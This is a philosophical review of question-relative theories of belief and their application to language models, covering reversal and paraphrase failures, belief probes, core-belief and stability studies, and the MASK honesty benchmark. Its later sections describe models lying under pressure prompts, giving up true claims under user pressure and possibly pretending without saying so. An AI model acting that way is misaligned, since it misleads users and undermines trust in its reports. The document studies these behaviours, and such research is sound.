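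Other philosophers have done the same by treating beliefs as sentences, or as structured like sentences. "A" and "A and B" are then different beliefs. But this doesn't explain which inferences people make automatically. Someone who believes that it is 8:30 pm seems to believe automatically that it is evening, although nothing in the form of the two sentences connects them.

### How views on different questions must fit together

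Hoek wants to describe a minimally rational person, who sees the immediate consequences of their beliefs but may miss the remote ones. His account needs two definitions:

- A **question-directed proposition** is a pair ⟨Q, A⟩ of a question Q and an answer A, which consists of one or more of Q's cells. Hoek shortens the name to "quizposition".
- A question R is **part of** a question Q if every complete answer to Q settles R. In terms of cells, each cell of R consists of one or more whole cells of Q.

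He then adds two rules. Harmonic Parts requires a person with a view on a question to have a matching view on each of its parts. They must believe an answer to a part if and only if their view on the whole question entails it. Non-Absurdity forbids believing an outright contradiction.

For example, every date belongs to a month, so "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?". If a woman believes that it is 13 March, she must also believe that it is March. If she has narrowed the date down to 13 March or 13 April, she must believe that it is March or April, but she can't yet believe that it is March, because that would rule out 13 April.

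The rules block the proof at its second step, because A and "A and B" now count as the same belief only if B answers a question that is part of the one A answers. William's belief that there will be no war does not include the belief that there will be no nuclear war, because the belief about nuclear war answers a question with more possible answers. Similarly, "the wall is blue" entails "the wall is blue or there is something wrong with the lights", but a person can believe the wall is blue without having considered the lights.

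### Blatant and opaque inconsistency

Hoek's rules forbid blatant inconsistency, which occurs when two beliefs contradict each other on a question that is part of both of the questions they answer. Suppose someone believes that Jill and Jack are over 21 and also believes that Jane and Jill are under 18. The first belief answers the question of how old Jill and Jack are, and the second answers the question of how old Jane and Jill are. Both questions include how old Jill is, and the two beliefs give conflicting answers to it.

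An inconsistency is opaque if the beliefs cannot all be true but don't contradict each other on any question they share. Hoek's rules allow this. In his example, Joe has three beliefs about the coming week:

- What do I have to do on Wednesday? Nothing.
- Do I have to go to Sarah's birthday party? Yes.
- When is Sarah's birthday party? On Wednesday.

These questions have no parts in common, so Joe can hold all three beliefs. But suppose he combines his belief about the day of the party with each of the other two. He then believes that he is free on Wednesday and the party is on Wednesday, and also that the party is on Wednesday and he has to go. These beliefs give opposite answers to whether he has to go to Sarah's party on Wednesday, so the inconsistency is now obvious and he has to give something up.

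Beliefs can also be opaquely inconsistent when their questions overlap. Someone might believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob and that Cob is taller than Hob. Each belief answers a question about two people's heights, so any two of the questions overlap on one person's height. But "Hob is taller than Nob" doesn't rule out any height for Nob, and neither does "Nob is taller than Cob", so the two beliefs don't conflict about him. The same is true of Hob and Cob. The contradiction appears only when someone asks how tall all three are. Hoek compares this to an Escher print of an impossible building, in which every small area makes sense.

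### Differences from fragmentation and from Yalcin's account

Separate fragments can give opposite answers to the same question, which Hoek's account forbids. Hoek's rules allow Lewis's three original beliefs about the street and the railway in Princeton, because these answer three questions with no parts in common. But on the fragmented account, Lewis also believes, when he is on the street, that the railway runs east–west. Hoek's rules do not let Lewis hold both that belief and his belief that the railway runs north–south.

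Fragmentation theorists could add a rule that no two fragments may contradict each other. Hoek replies that this would be arbitrary, since one could equally require any four or five fragments to be consistent. It would also be unclear how separate fragments could stay consistent. He suggests that true fragmentation may occur in people with split brains or dissociative disorders, who arguably fall short of minimal rationality. Elga and Rayo's witness is a hard case for him, because she contradicts herself about what the man looked like but otherwise seems ordinary.

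Hoek's account is also stricter than Yalcin's, which does not require a person's answers to different questions to fit together. Stalnaker's example of an absent-minded detective supports Yalcin's account. The detective believes that the butler did it but has overlooked the chauffeur. If he thought of the chauffeur, he might become less sure. On Yalcin's account, he can believe that the butler did it relative to "Was it the butler?" and be undecided relative to "Was it the butler, the chauffeur or neither?". On Hoek's account, once he has a view on the larger question, he must either conclude that the chauffeur is innocent or change his mind about the butler.

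Some recent work allows rational people to give conflicting answers to related questions. *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević, 2025) describes drawing a marble at random from an urn with 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. If you are asked which colour it is, it seems reasonable to think it is blue, but if you are only asked whether it is blue, it seems reasonable to think it is not, because 55 of the 100 marbles are other colours.

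Hoek's rules forbid this pair of beliefs, because "Is it blue?" is part of "What colour is it?". But belief here is weaker than being sure. Holguín argues that to think something is to guess that it answers the question at hand, and a person can reasonably guess differently when the alternatives change. The two views may therefore describe different states of mind.

### Inference as asking a larger question

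On Hoek's account, a person can draw an inference by taking up a new question, without learning anything about the world. Suppose Cob believes that Hob is five foot five and that Nob is five foot six, but has never compared them. He then asks how tall both men are. This larger question includes the question of each man's height, so Cob's view on it must include both measurements. It also includes the question of who is taller, so he must now believe that Nob is taller than Hob.

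Formally, Cob has only added the belief that one of the larger question's cells is true. Hoek calls this a tautological update because the added belief must be true. The update can still affect Cob's other views, since changing a view on one question can affect views on questions that overlap with it.

This gives Hoek a richer account of deduction than fragmentation does. Some fragmentation theorists hold that deduction consists in joining separate beliefs, but the number of joins can't explain why some conclusions are much harder to prove than others. Joining the nine axioms of arithmetic takes eight steps whether the conclusion is that 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3 or Fermat's Last Theorem, which took centuries longer to prove. Hoek's account doesn't cover all deduction either. In a proof by contradiction, for example, the reasoner temporarily assumes something false, which is not the same as asking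 a question.

Hoek names three obstacles to asking the right question:

- **A person may be unable to frame it.** William could not ask about nuclear war because he lacked the concept. Concepts can also help when a person could already distinguish the possibilities. The mathematician Leonhard Euler solved the puzzle of whether one can walk around Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once by treating the city as a network of points and lines.
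- **The question may be too large to handle.** Hoek says that in a new city he can learn the way from the hotel to the square and from the square to the museum, but can't work out a short cut back. His friend can, from the same information, because she has a view on the layout of the whole city.
- **A person may not know which question to ask.** Even an easy question is no help to someone who doesn't think of it or who dismisses it as irrelevant.

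Anyone who had a view on every question would believe everything their beliefs entail and have no inconsistent beliefs, because any two questions combine into a larger one, and they would have a view on that too. Hoek concludes that limits on the number and size of the questions people can handle keep people from being perfectly rational.

He illustrates the last obstacle with a puzzle from psychology. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? In one survey, 86% of people said there was not enough information to tell.

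The answer is yes. If Kate is married, Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at a married person. If she is unmarried, she is looking at George, who is married. Most people could follow this reasoning once someone asked them whether Kate is married. Perhaps they don't ask themselves because the puzzle leaves her status out, which makes it seem unimportant.

### How questions guide action

Stalnaker considered question-relative belief in 1991 but doubted that it could explain both how people act and how they answer questions. In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) responds that every choice raises a question. He gives the example of a guest who must bring wine to a dinner without knowing what food will be served. The table shows how well each wine would go with each dish.

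| | Chicken | Beef | Herring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rosé | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The columns are the cells of the question "What's for dinner?". A choice raises a question if the value of each option depends only on which cell is true. On Hoek's principle, when a choice raises a question, people who hold a belief in answer to it avoid any option that is worse than another if the belief is true. If the guest believes that dinner is not beef, only the chicken and herring columns remain. White is better than red and rosé in both, so the guest will bring white.

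Hoek uses this principle to explain uneven recall. In his example, Juliet comes home to a note saying that someone called. She can read only the last four digits of the caller's number, 6300, and immediately recognises the number as Romeo's. Later, in a phone booth, she dials 212-529 and realises that she can't remember the last four digits. According to Hoek, she has an answer to the question she faced at home, "Whose number ends in 6300?", but not to the one she faced in the phone booth, "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?"

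He prefers this to explanations in which a belief guides action only under separately specified conditions, as in Elga and Rayo's access tables. If someone asks why Mary eats beans every day, we can normally just answer that she thinks they will keep her healthy. But if beliefs guided people only on special occasions, we should expect Mary to eat beans only on those occasions.

### The closure problem returns

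Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024), in *Idle Questions*, argue that Hoek's account still makes people believe far too much. In their main example, Chip knows by heart that the security code on his debit card is 107:

1. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime. If it is 107, it is prime, and if it is 108, it is not.
2. "Is the code prime?" is therefore part of "What is the code?".
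3. Chip's view on the code must match his view on each part, so he must believe that his code is prime.

By the same reasoning, Chip must believe that his code is the 28th prime number, along with every other mathematical truth about 107. Missing concepts or inattention can't explain why he doesn't believe these things, because he may know what a prime is and be wondering whether his code is one.

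Hoek's own example of the eggs has the same problem. Suppose Joe is asked how many cartons there are and how many eggs each contains, and he believes that there are 13 cartons of a dozen eggs each. He must then also believe that there are 156 eggs in total, because a complete answer to that question determines the total.

Yalcin's account does not require Chip's answers to different questions to match, but it still faces the problem. In an earlier paper, *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* (2022), the same philosophers point out that "the code is prime" is a partial answer to "What is the code?", because it rules out every code that isn't prime. Since 107 is prime, the account implies that anyone who believes the code is 107 must also believe that it is prime.

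Juliet's case may be a bigger problem for Hoek, because he introduced it to support his account. In the phone booth, she believes that Romeo's number starts with 212-529, which is a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?". At home, she showed that she believes it ends in 6300. Whether it ends in 6300 is part of the question of what the number is, so Harmonic Parts requires her to combine the two beliefs and dial the whole number.

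Changing the question does not help. "Whose number ends in 6300?" and "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" both include whether Romeo's number ends in 6300, so Juliet's views on them must agree about that. She is standing in a phone booth trying to work out the last four digits, which makes it hard for Hoek to say that she has no view on them at all. The same argument applies to Elga and Rayo's Jack. "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" and "Who lives in 23-H?" both include whether she lives in 23-H, so if Jack has any view on who lives there, he should be able to name her.

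Finally, Hoek's account still treats some equivalent beliefs as identical, because it distinguishes them only when they answer different questions, and it counts equivalent questions as the same question. For example, "107 is prime" and "107 either is or isn't prime" are both true in every possible world. On this account, they are therefore the same belief when they answer "Is 107 prime?", so anyone who accepts the trivial second claim already believes that 107 is prime.

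### Possible replies

Kipper and colleagues consider three replies that Hoek could make. One is to borrow Stalnaker's idea that ignorance of mathematics is ignorance about language. Chip would then believe that his code is prime, but not that the sentence "my code is prime" is true, which is strange for someone who understands the sentence. Chip might also want a prime code for security reasons, and then his choice would depend on the number, not on any sentence. And if the reply worked, defenders of the possible-worlds model could use it too, which would weaken the case for bringing in questions.

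Another reply is to add impossible worlds, including some where the code is 107 but not prime. Knowing the code would then no longer settle whether it is prime. But there would also be impossible worlds where it is 5 July but not July, so the month would no longer be part of the date, and Hoek's rules would apply to almost nothing.

He could also drop the rules that cause the trouble, but he derives them from his principle about action, so he would have to give up that principle too and would again need an answer to Stalnaker. However, Kipper and colleagues note that his derivation of the rule for combining beliefs, which causes the problem with Juliet, relies on a questionable assumption. He might therefore be able to drop that rule alone, although he uses it elsewhere. Dropping it would explain why Juliet can't dial the number, but Chip would still have to believe that his code is prime.

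### Dispositions and algorithms

Even with better rules, relating beliefs to questions would leave many failures unexplained. A chess player can see the whole position and know a procedure for working out whether either side can force checkmate, but not have time to finish it. By Yalcin's measure, "What is the position?" takes about 133 bits and "Is there a forced checkmate?" takes only one. The harder question takes fewer bits because the measure counts distinctions, not the time needed to find the answer. Chip might also recognize his code among several options but be unable to recall it unprompted, or forget it under stress, even though the question stays the same.

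Kipper and colleagues propose that belief depends on a person's circumstances more generally, including the question, how someone asks it, and the person's state of mind and surroundings. It also depends on the algorithms, or mental procedures, they use to reach a decision. Roughly, a person believes something if, in the circumstances normal for that belief, they use a procedure that leads them to act on the information in the time available. Acting on the information means avoiding options that would be worse if it were true, as the guest does with the wine.

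Each belief has its own normal circumstances, so a person can believe something without believing what it entails, or even what is equivalent to it. To believe that his code is one of 101, 103, 107 and so on, Chip needs a procedure for quickly answering yes when someone reads him that list. To believe that the code is a three-digit prime, he needs a procedure for quickly answering yes when someone asks whether it is prime. He may have the first procedure but not the second, or the second may take him too long.

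The proposal also explains why people who hold one belief often hold a related one. Most people test whether 294 is divisible by 6 by checking whether it is divisible by 2 and by 3, so those who believe that it is divisible by 6 usually believe that it is even. But someone who had memorised a list of multiples of 6 might not believe that it is even. Elga and Rayo's access tables also use circumstances, but as Kipper and colleagues read them, a person who can access some information in a given condition can also access everything that information entails. The proposal avoids this because a conclusion that takes too long to reach does not count as believed.

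Hoek's point about Mary and her beans applies here too, because it is harder to predict what people will do if their beliefs guide them only in the right circumstances. Kipper and colleagues reply that this is true of dispositions in general. A struck match lights only if there is oxygen, but its flammability still explains why it lights.

The comparison works for matches because chemists can say beforehand what a match needs to light. Nobody has given a general way to identify which circumstances are normal for a particular belief, so the proposal, which Kipper and colleagues call tentative, faces the same objection as access tables. It predicts nothing if the normal circumstances are chosen after a mistake.

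## Which account of belief fits language models

DebateLab@KIT, a group of computational philosophy projects, asks which beliefs to attribute to a model that argues convincingly for a claim but strongly denies it in a slightly different context. At least four answers are possible. The model might have a single coherent set of beliefs that it sometimes fails to express. It might have information it can use only in certain conditions, as in Elga and Rayo's access tables. Its beliefs might be answers to particular questions, as Hoek proposes. Or it might have no beliefs at all.

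Elga, Rayo and Hoek wrote about people, and nobody seems to have published a systematic application of their accounts to language models. Applying them therefore requires interpretation, and the philosophers might disagree with the results.

### Four accounts and four failures

Suppose a model names the Boardwalk when a user asks where Oasis first played. It could still go wrong in four ways:

- **Paraphrase:** It names another club, the Haçienda, when the user asks which club hosted the first Oasis gig.
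- **Reversal:** It names the Stone Roses when the user asks which band first played at the Boardwalk.
- **Two steps:** It correctly says that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, but answers "London" when the user asks which city Oasis first played in.
- **Activations:** Under some wording it names the Haçienda, although a probe on its activations ranks the Boardwalk higher.

| Account | Paraphrase | Reversal | Two steps | Activations |
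| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One coherent set | One answer misreports the belief | One answer misreports the belief | The answer misreports the belief | The answer misreports the belief |
| Access table | Each wording gives access to different information | The band gives access to the club, but not the reverse | The model can access each fact, but not both together | No belief, unless some prompt brings the answer out |
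| Question-relative belief | Ruled out | Possible only if the model has no view on the reverse question | Possible | No explanation, since the question is the same |
| No beliefs | Neither answer expresses a belief | Neither answer expresses a belief | No inference to expect | The probe reads information, not a belief |

The view that a model has a single coherent set of beliefs can explain every failure, but only by assuming each time that the output misrepresents those beliefs. That assumption is plausible for an occasional error, but less so for reversals, where models fail in the same direction on fact after fact, or for two-step questions, where success depends on how the model learned the second fact.

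### The reversal case on Hoek's account

In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, two beliefs are blatantly inconsistent if they contradict each other on a particular question. Hoek's definitions apply to the Oasis example as follows:

1. Every complete answer to "Where did Oasis first play?" settles whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. The yes-or-no question is therefore part of the larger one.
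2. Every complete answer to "Which band first played at the Boardwalk?" settles it too. The yes-or-no question is therefore part of both.
3. A model that believes the answer to the first question is the Boardwalk must believe that the answer to the shared part is yes.
4. If the model also believes that the only band to have first played there was the Stone Roses, it must believe that the answer to the shared part is no. It is blatantly inconsistent.

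A model with no view on the reverse question has only the first belief, so it is consistent. It might answer that it doesn't know which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, even though it can answer where Oasis played theirs.

If several bands played their first gig at the same club, the answer "the Stone Roses" would not rule out Oasis. But Hoek's rules would still require the model's view on the reverse question to include Oasis, because a view on a question must match the believer's views on all its parts. Even a vague view, such as that it was some band from Manchester, would break this rule. A model that leaves out Oasis therefore follows the rules only if it has no view at all on the reverse question.

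A wrong name doesn't prove that a model has a view, since it may be guessing. In the experiments by Berglund and colleagues, the correct name was no more likely than a random one, which suggests that the models had no view rather than a false one. A tester could ask the reverse question many times. If the model names a different band each time, it is probably guessing. If it always names the Stone Roses, it may have a false belief, or it may just favour a name it often wrote in training. Asking directly whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk would help, because a model that answers yes but still names the Stone Roses as the only band has contradicted itself on the shared part.

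### Paraphrases, two-step questions and activations

"Where did Oasis first play?" and "Which club hosted the first Oasis gig?" have the same possible answers if everyone assumes the gig was at a club, so Hoek treats them as the same question. If a model sincerely answers the Boardwalk to one and the Haçienda to the other, it has contradicted itself on a single question, and tying beliefs to questions cannot excuse that. Yalcin's version doesn't help, because it also gives a believer one view on each question. A defender could say that one of the answers doesn't express a belief, or that the model is less than minimally rational.

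Two-step failures fit Hoek's account better. Knowing which club Oasis first played at doesn't settle which city the club was in, or vice versa. The three questions have no parts in common, so a model can answer that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, and that the club where Oasis first played was in London, all without blatant inconsistency. If the model thinks before answering, it may consider the larger question of which club it was and where it stood, which makes the conflict obvious. But experiments with small models found that practice with the second fact in other combined questions helps a model to use it, and Hoek's account doesn't predict this.

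Question-relative belief doesn't help explain a gap between a model's activations and its answers, because the question is the same for both. An access table lists only information that the believer can use, so it leaves out a right answer that only a probe can extract. If another prompt brings the answer out, as a choice between two labelled options did for a model that Ding and Zhang tested, the answer belongs in a new row of the table.

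An access table can therefore describe most of these failures. But if it had a row for every wording that changed the answer, it would only be a list of prompts, and Norby's objection to fragments would apply to it.

### Predicting answers to unseen prompts

To avoid this, researchers could fill in a table from some wordings and facts, then use it to predict a model's answers to others. A row would be worth including if it improved these predictions, which a row for reverse questions might do and a row for a single sentence probably wouldn't.

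Calderon and colleagues' results for GPT-5 show roughly how such a test could work. They imply that, without thinking, GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for about 78% of the encoded facts on which it passed both direct ones, and for about 53% of the others. Success in one direction therefore helps predict success in the other, but far from perfectly. The next step would be to check whether success on one direct wording predicts success on the other direct wording better than it predicts success on a reverse question. If it does, direction should have its own row.

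In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a test of this kind on questions with uncertain answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each case, the researchers used three prompts to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision.

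If a model has a single degree of belief about a case, that number should predict all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call it z and assume a simple relationship for each decision:

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

The numbers a and b can differ between prompts but are the same for every case. Because b must be positive, a more confident model is more likely to act. The researchers estimated a, b and the other settings from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

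For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80 and 95% of pairs of answers correctly, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. A version of the method also made good predictions for the strongest models when the area or the style of prompt was new.

Most of the decision prompts presented the same choice in different ways. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain is rp − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). If r is 2, the model should bet when p is above a third. The same threshold applies if the prompt states it directly or says that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was a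 bet, but the strongest model treated the three versions almost alike.

This is good evidence that a capable model can act on the same degree of belief across many prompts, but all 16 prompts concern the same unknown and include the same description of the case, so the experiment doesn't test reversals, two-step questions or the recall of obscure facts. A simple formula that computed a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would also pass the test. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

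The evidence suggests a mixed account. Treating a capable model as having one view per question is often a good approximation. But an access table with a few broad rows is likely to predict more of the model's behavior across directions and inferences than a single coherent set of beliefs would.

### What makes an internal state a belief

Some philosophers think that attributing beliefs to a model requires more than successful prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting a model's internal representation as belief-like. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

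- **Accuracy:** What a probe reads from the representation is mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** The readings fit together logically, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** The same way of reading the representation works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
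- **Use:** The model relies on the representation when it produces text.

No single criterion is enough. The two philosophers' earlier work showed that accurate probes can fail on negated sentences and that properties other than truth can also be coherent.

To apply the coherence criterion to paraphrase failures, a researcher could give a model two wordings of a question and compare the probe readings for each. If the readings agree but the answers don't, the model may have one belief that it sometimes fails to express. If the readings also differ, the belief itself may depend on the wording. Under the criterion of use, a hidden answer that never affects the model's output would not count as a belief.

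Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they doubt that behaviour is informative enough. Unlike a person, a model that bets on a claim has no money at stake. Later results from Smolin and Wilder suggest that answers to bets can still be informative, at least for the strongest models.

Sceptics reject the search for beliefs altogether. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people keep track of what is true because it is useful. A model might do the same to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein try to answer another objection, that a system whose only inputs are strings of text cannot understand prompts about the outside world.

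Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a different doubt in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They grant that models represent the world, but point out that not every representation is a belief. A man who imagines that he is the head chef at a French restaurant isn't making a mistake just because it is false. If he believes it, he is making a mistake, because beliefs are supposed to be true.

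According to Hofweber and colleagues, the internal states of a model that has only learned to continue text are supposed to help it predict that text. A false representation serves that purpose if it improves the predictions. Such a model therefore generally has no beliefs, and coherence norms, such as the rule against believing both a claim and its negation, don't apply to it. If developers fine-tune the model to be truthful, its internal states are also supposed to be true. The model can then have beliefs, and the norms apply.

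On this view, what a model believes depends on why developers trained it as they did. Hofweber and colleagues say that training on text chosen for its truth can produce beliefs, whereas training on text that happens to be true may not. Two models with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs, even though they would respond identically to every prompt. The distinction may matter for deciding which norms apply, but it can't help predict what a model will write.

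Hofweber and colleagues also define how strongly a model believes a claim p. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and compare the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing:

strength of belief in p = P(agrees) / [P(agrees) + P(disagrees)]

If a model is asked whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, and it agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, the strength of its belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The measure treats a bias towards "yes" as belief, so the small Qwen model that accepted every logical conclusion would count as believing them all. Hofweber and colleagues point out that it also fails for a model that lies, because it measures only the belief that the model's answers reveal.

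Contradictions are hard to interpret even in a truthful model. The text it learned from contradicts itself, so inconsistent answers could be a failure of rationality or could accurately reflect that text. Inconsistency also doesn't prove that the model has no beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the rules of probability.

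### The model, the conversation and the character

Two answers that seem to contradict each other might not do so if they belong to different believers. Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs belong to a model as a whole or to a model together with the text it has written so far. For each of 30 cases per area, they had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. But answers that followed one piece still helped to predict those that followed another, so the beliefs seem to belong partly to the model as a whole and partly to the model together with its text.

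Others attribute beliefs to the character that a model is playing. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) treats accurate and logically coherent beliefs as character traits. It uses a behavioural definition, close to one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked directly. By this standard, models can show fairly accurate and coherent beliefs on particular sets of questions, though according to the paper, answers to questions give only limited evidence of belief.

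The character view makes sense of a model that plays an astronomer in one conversation and a flat-Earther in another. It also helps with the role-play scenes in which a character repeated a conversation in a language it didn't understand, since the model had information that the character was not supposed to have. Ordinary paraphrases are harder to explain this way, because a user who rewords a question about Oasis has not asked for a new character. Positing a new character for each wording would reduce the account to the list of prompts again.

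A model's internal workings may be divided even when its character stays the same. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified self and that's not a bug* reports Anthropic's finding that its model Claude uses separate, unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The article concludes that assuming models have humanlike mental coherence may be a mistake. Separate mechanisms make contradictions possible, but they can also agree nearly all the time, so behavioural tests are needed to measure how often they disagree.

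### Core beliefs

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others because more depends on them. Someone who hears that a friend has moved house will usually accept it, but will not give up arithmetic after losing an argument about it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models protect any beliefs in this way.

Eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 defended five claims in 20-turn conversations: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The user applied social pressure and general sceptical arguments, but gave no evidence against the claims themselves. A model failed if it endorsed the false alternative or openly suspended judgement.

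Every model in the first group failed on every claim, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models resisted social pressure much better, but each still eventually gave way, usually after sceptical arguments about whether a model can know anything. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these claims as core beliefs under the tested conditions.

The study counted a model as failing on a claim if it lapsed in even one of 100 replies, collected over five runs of each conversation. It also didn't test minor facts for comparison. Even if models sometimes abandon arithmetic, they may do so far less readily than they abandon the name of a club in Manchester. The researchers didn't test people in the same conversations either. It is also possible that a model that gives in is only going along with the user. The prompts discouraged this, and the researchers excluded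 openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out models pretending without saying so.

### Graded belief stability

Firmness can also be a matter of degree. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how well a belief holds up alongside the other claims that a model accepts or has not ruled out. In their example, a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable. Their measure is:

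stability of P = claims x for which P stays above the belief threshold, given x / all claims x that the model does not disbelieve

Suppose there are 200 other claims x that a model doesn't disbelieve. If it still believes P given x for 176 of them, the stability of P is 176/200 = 0.88. To estimate these values, Dies and colleagues trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, then applied similar probes to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

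They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. Typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical treatments. How strongly a model believed a statement explained less than half of the variation in stability. However, the exact values depend heavily on the estimation method, and an alternative method pushed them towards 1.

Dies and colleagues then checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired statements that a model believed about equally strongly but with different stability, and had a user challenge the model's verdict on each three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the model's first answer shifted more, on average, for the less stable statements. But the differences were small. Only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero, and one was clearly below. The same statements also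 tended to be fragile across models, so the 30 results are not independent.

An access table shows where a model can use a piece of information, and a score like this can add how easily other information will dislodge it.

### Scoring contradictions and missed consequences

Accuracy scores treat a contradiction and a missed inference alike. Suppose two models can say where each of 100 bands first played. Asked the reverse questions, both get 70 right. For the other 30, one model says that it doesn't know, and the other consistently names the wrong band and denies that the right one played there. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second model contradicts itself. Two scores would separate the cases. One is the compositionality gap, with refusals counted as missed inferences. The other covers paraphrases and reversals:

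contradiction rate = pairs of answers that conflict on a shared question / pairs in which the model answered both

A high contradiction rate is more serious than a high rate of missed inferences, because neither of two conflicting answers reliably shows what the model believes. A missed inference may only mean that the model needed more time to reason. Both scores need the same controls for refusals and random variation as other measures of consistency.

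Neither score would detect a belief that changes without producing a contradiction. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which a model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model might switch from a dog to a cat, and if every answer so far fits both, nobody would notice until it revealed the object.

A change of answer after a challenge also needs separate treatment, because the challenge gives the model new input. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a standard that requires neither stubbornness nor compliance. On average, a model should not defer to the user more often when it is confident in its answer than when it is unsure.

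## What unused knowledge means for judging honesty

A model that answers a plain question correctly and then gives the wrong answer under pressure may be lying, or it may have failed to recall the fact the second time. Researchers who call such answers lies usually rely on an argument like this:

1. A speaker lies if it asserts something it believes is false in order to make someone believe it.
2. A model believes what it says when someone asks it a neutral question.
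3. Under pressure, the model asserts something that contradicts its neutral answer.
4. Therefore, the model lies under pressure.

Researchers use versions of this argument to decide what to label as a lie. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In the training examples, a reply counts as a lie if the model was prompted to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

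### Whether a contradiction is a lie

Suppose a promoter asks a model for a press release claiming that Oasis played its first gig at the Haçienda. The model writes the release, although it answers "the Boardwalk" when someone asks it directly where the gig took place.

The first premise requires an intention to mislead. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying more broadly, as making a false statement while believing it to be false. By that definition, a model that plays a flat-Earther in a comedy sketch is lying, although nobody is supposed to believe the character. The press release is closer to an ordinary lie, because its readers are supposed to believe it.

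The second premise gives neutral questions a special status. In an access table like Elga and Rayo's, a plain question is just one elicitation condition, and a model that can access a fact there may be unable to access it when writing promotional copy. Ul Islam and colleagues found that models often get a fact right in a short answer and wrong in a long one, even without any pressure.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the model can still use its belief while making the false statement. Cooney and colleagues require this, and point out that some earlier studies counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context.

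Hoek's account makes the missing premise easier to defend. The release has to name a club, so writing it raises the question of where Oasis first played, and the model already has a view on that. Hoek's rules don't allow an opposite view on the same question, so either the release doesn't express what the model believes, or the model is less than minimally rational. On the access-table account, one would have to check whether the model can name the Boardwalk in an honest press release before concluding anything from the dishonest one.

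### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the argument into a test with 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Most examples concern a proposition whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

To find out what a model believes about a proposition, the researchers ask it three times in a neutral way. If the answer is yes or no, they also ask two related questions. If the model's answers vary or conflict, they treat it as having no belief about the proposition, so nothing it says about that proposition can count as a lie.

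The model also receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to say something false. Another model then works out which answer, if any, each reply commits to. "Some people say" doesn't count as a commitment. The model is honest if its reply under pressure matches its belief, and it lies if the two differ. It may also evade the question. The main score is:

honesty score = 1 − (examples in which the model lies / all examples)

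Accuracy is a separate score that compares the belief with the truth. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic method on 86.4% of them.

How well the result supports a charge of lying depends on the kind of pressure. In 27% of the 500 private examples, the model's instructions contain the relevant facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, so failed recall is unlikely to explain a false answer. Another 20.6% concern widely documented facts. But a further 20.6% ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, which can lead a model to a wrong answer even if it has no reason to mislead. The rest ask for disinformation, invite the model to make up statistics, or challenge it about a falsehood it has already stated.

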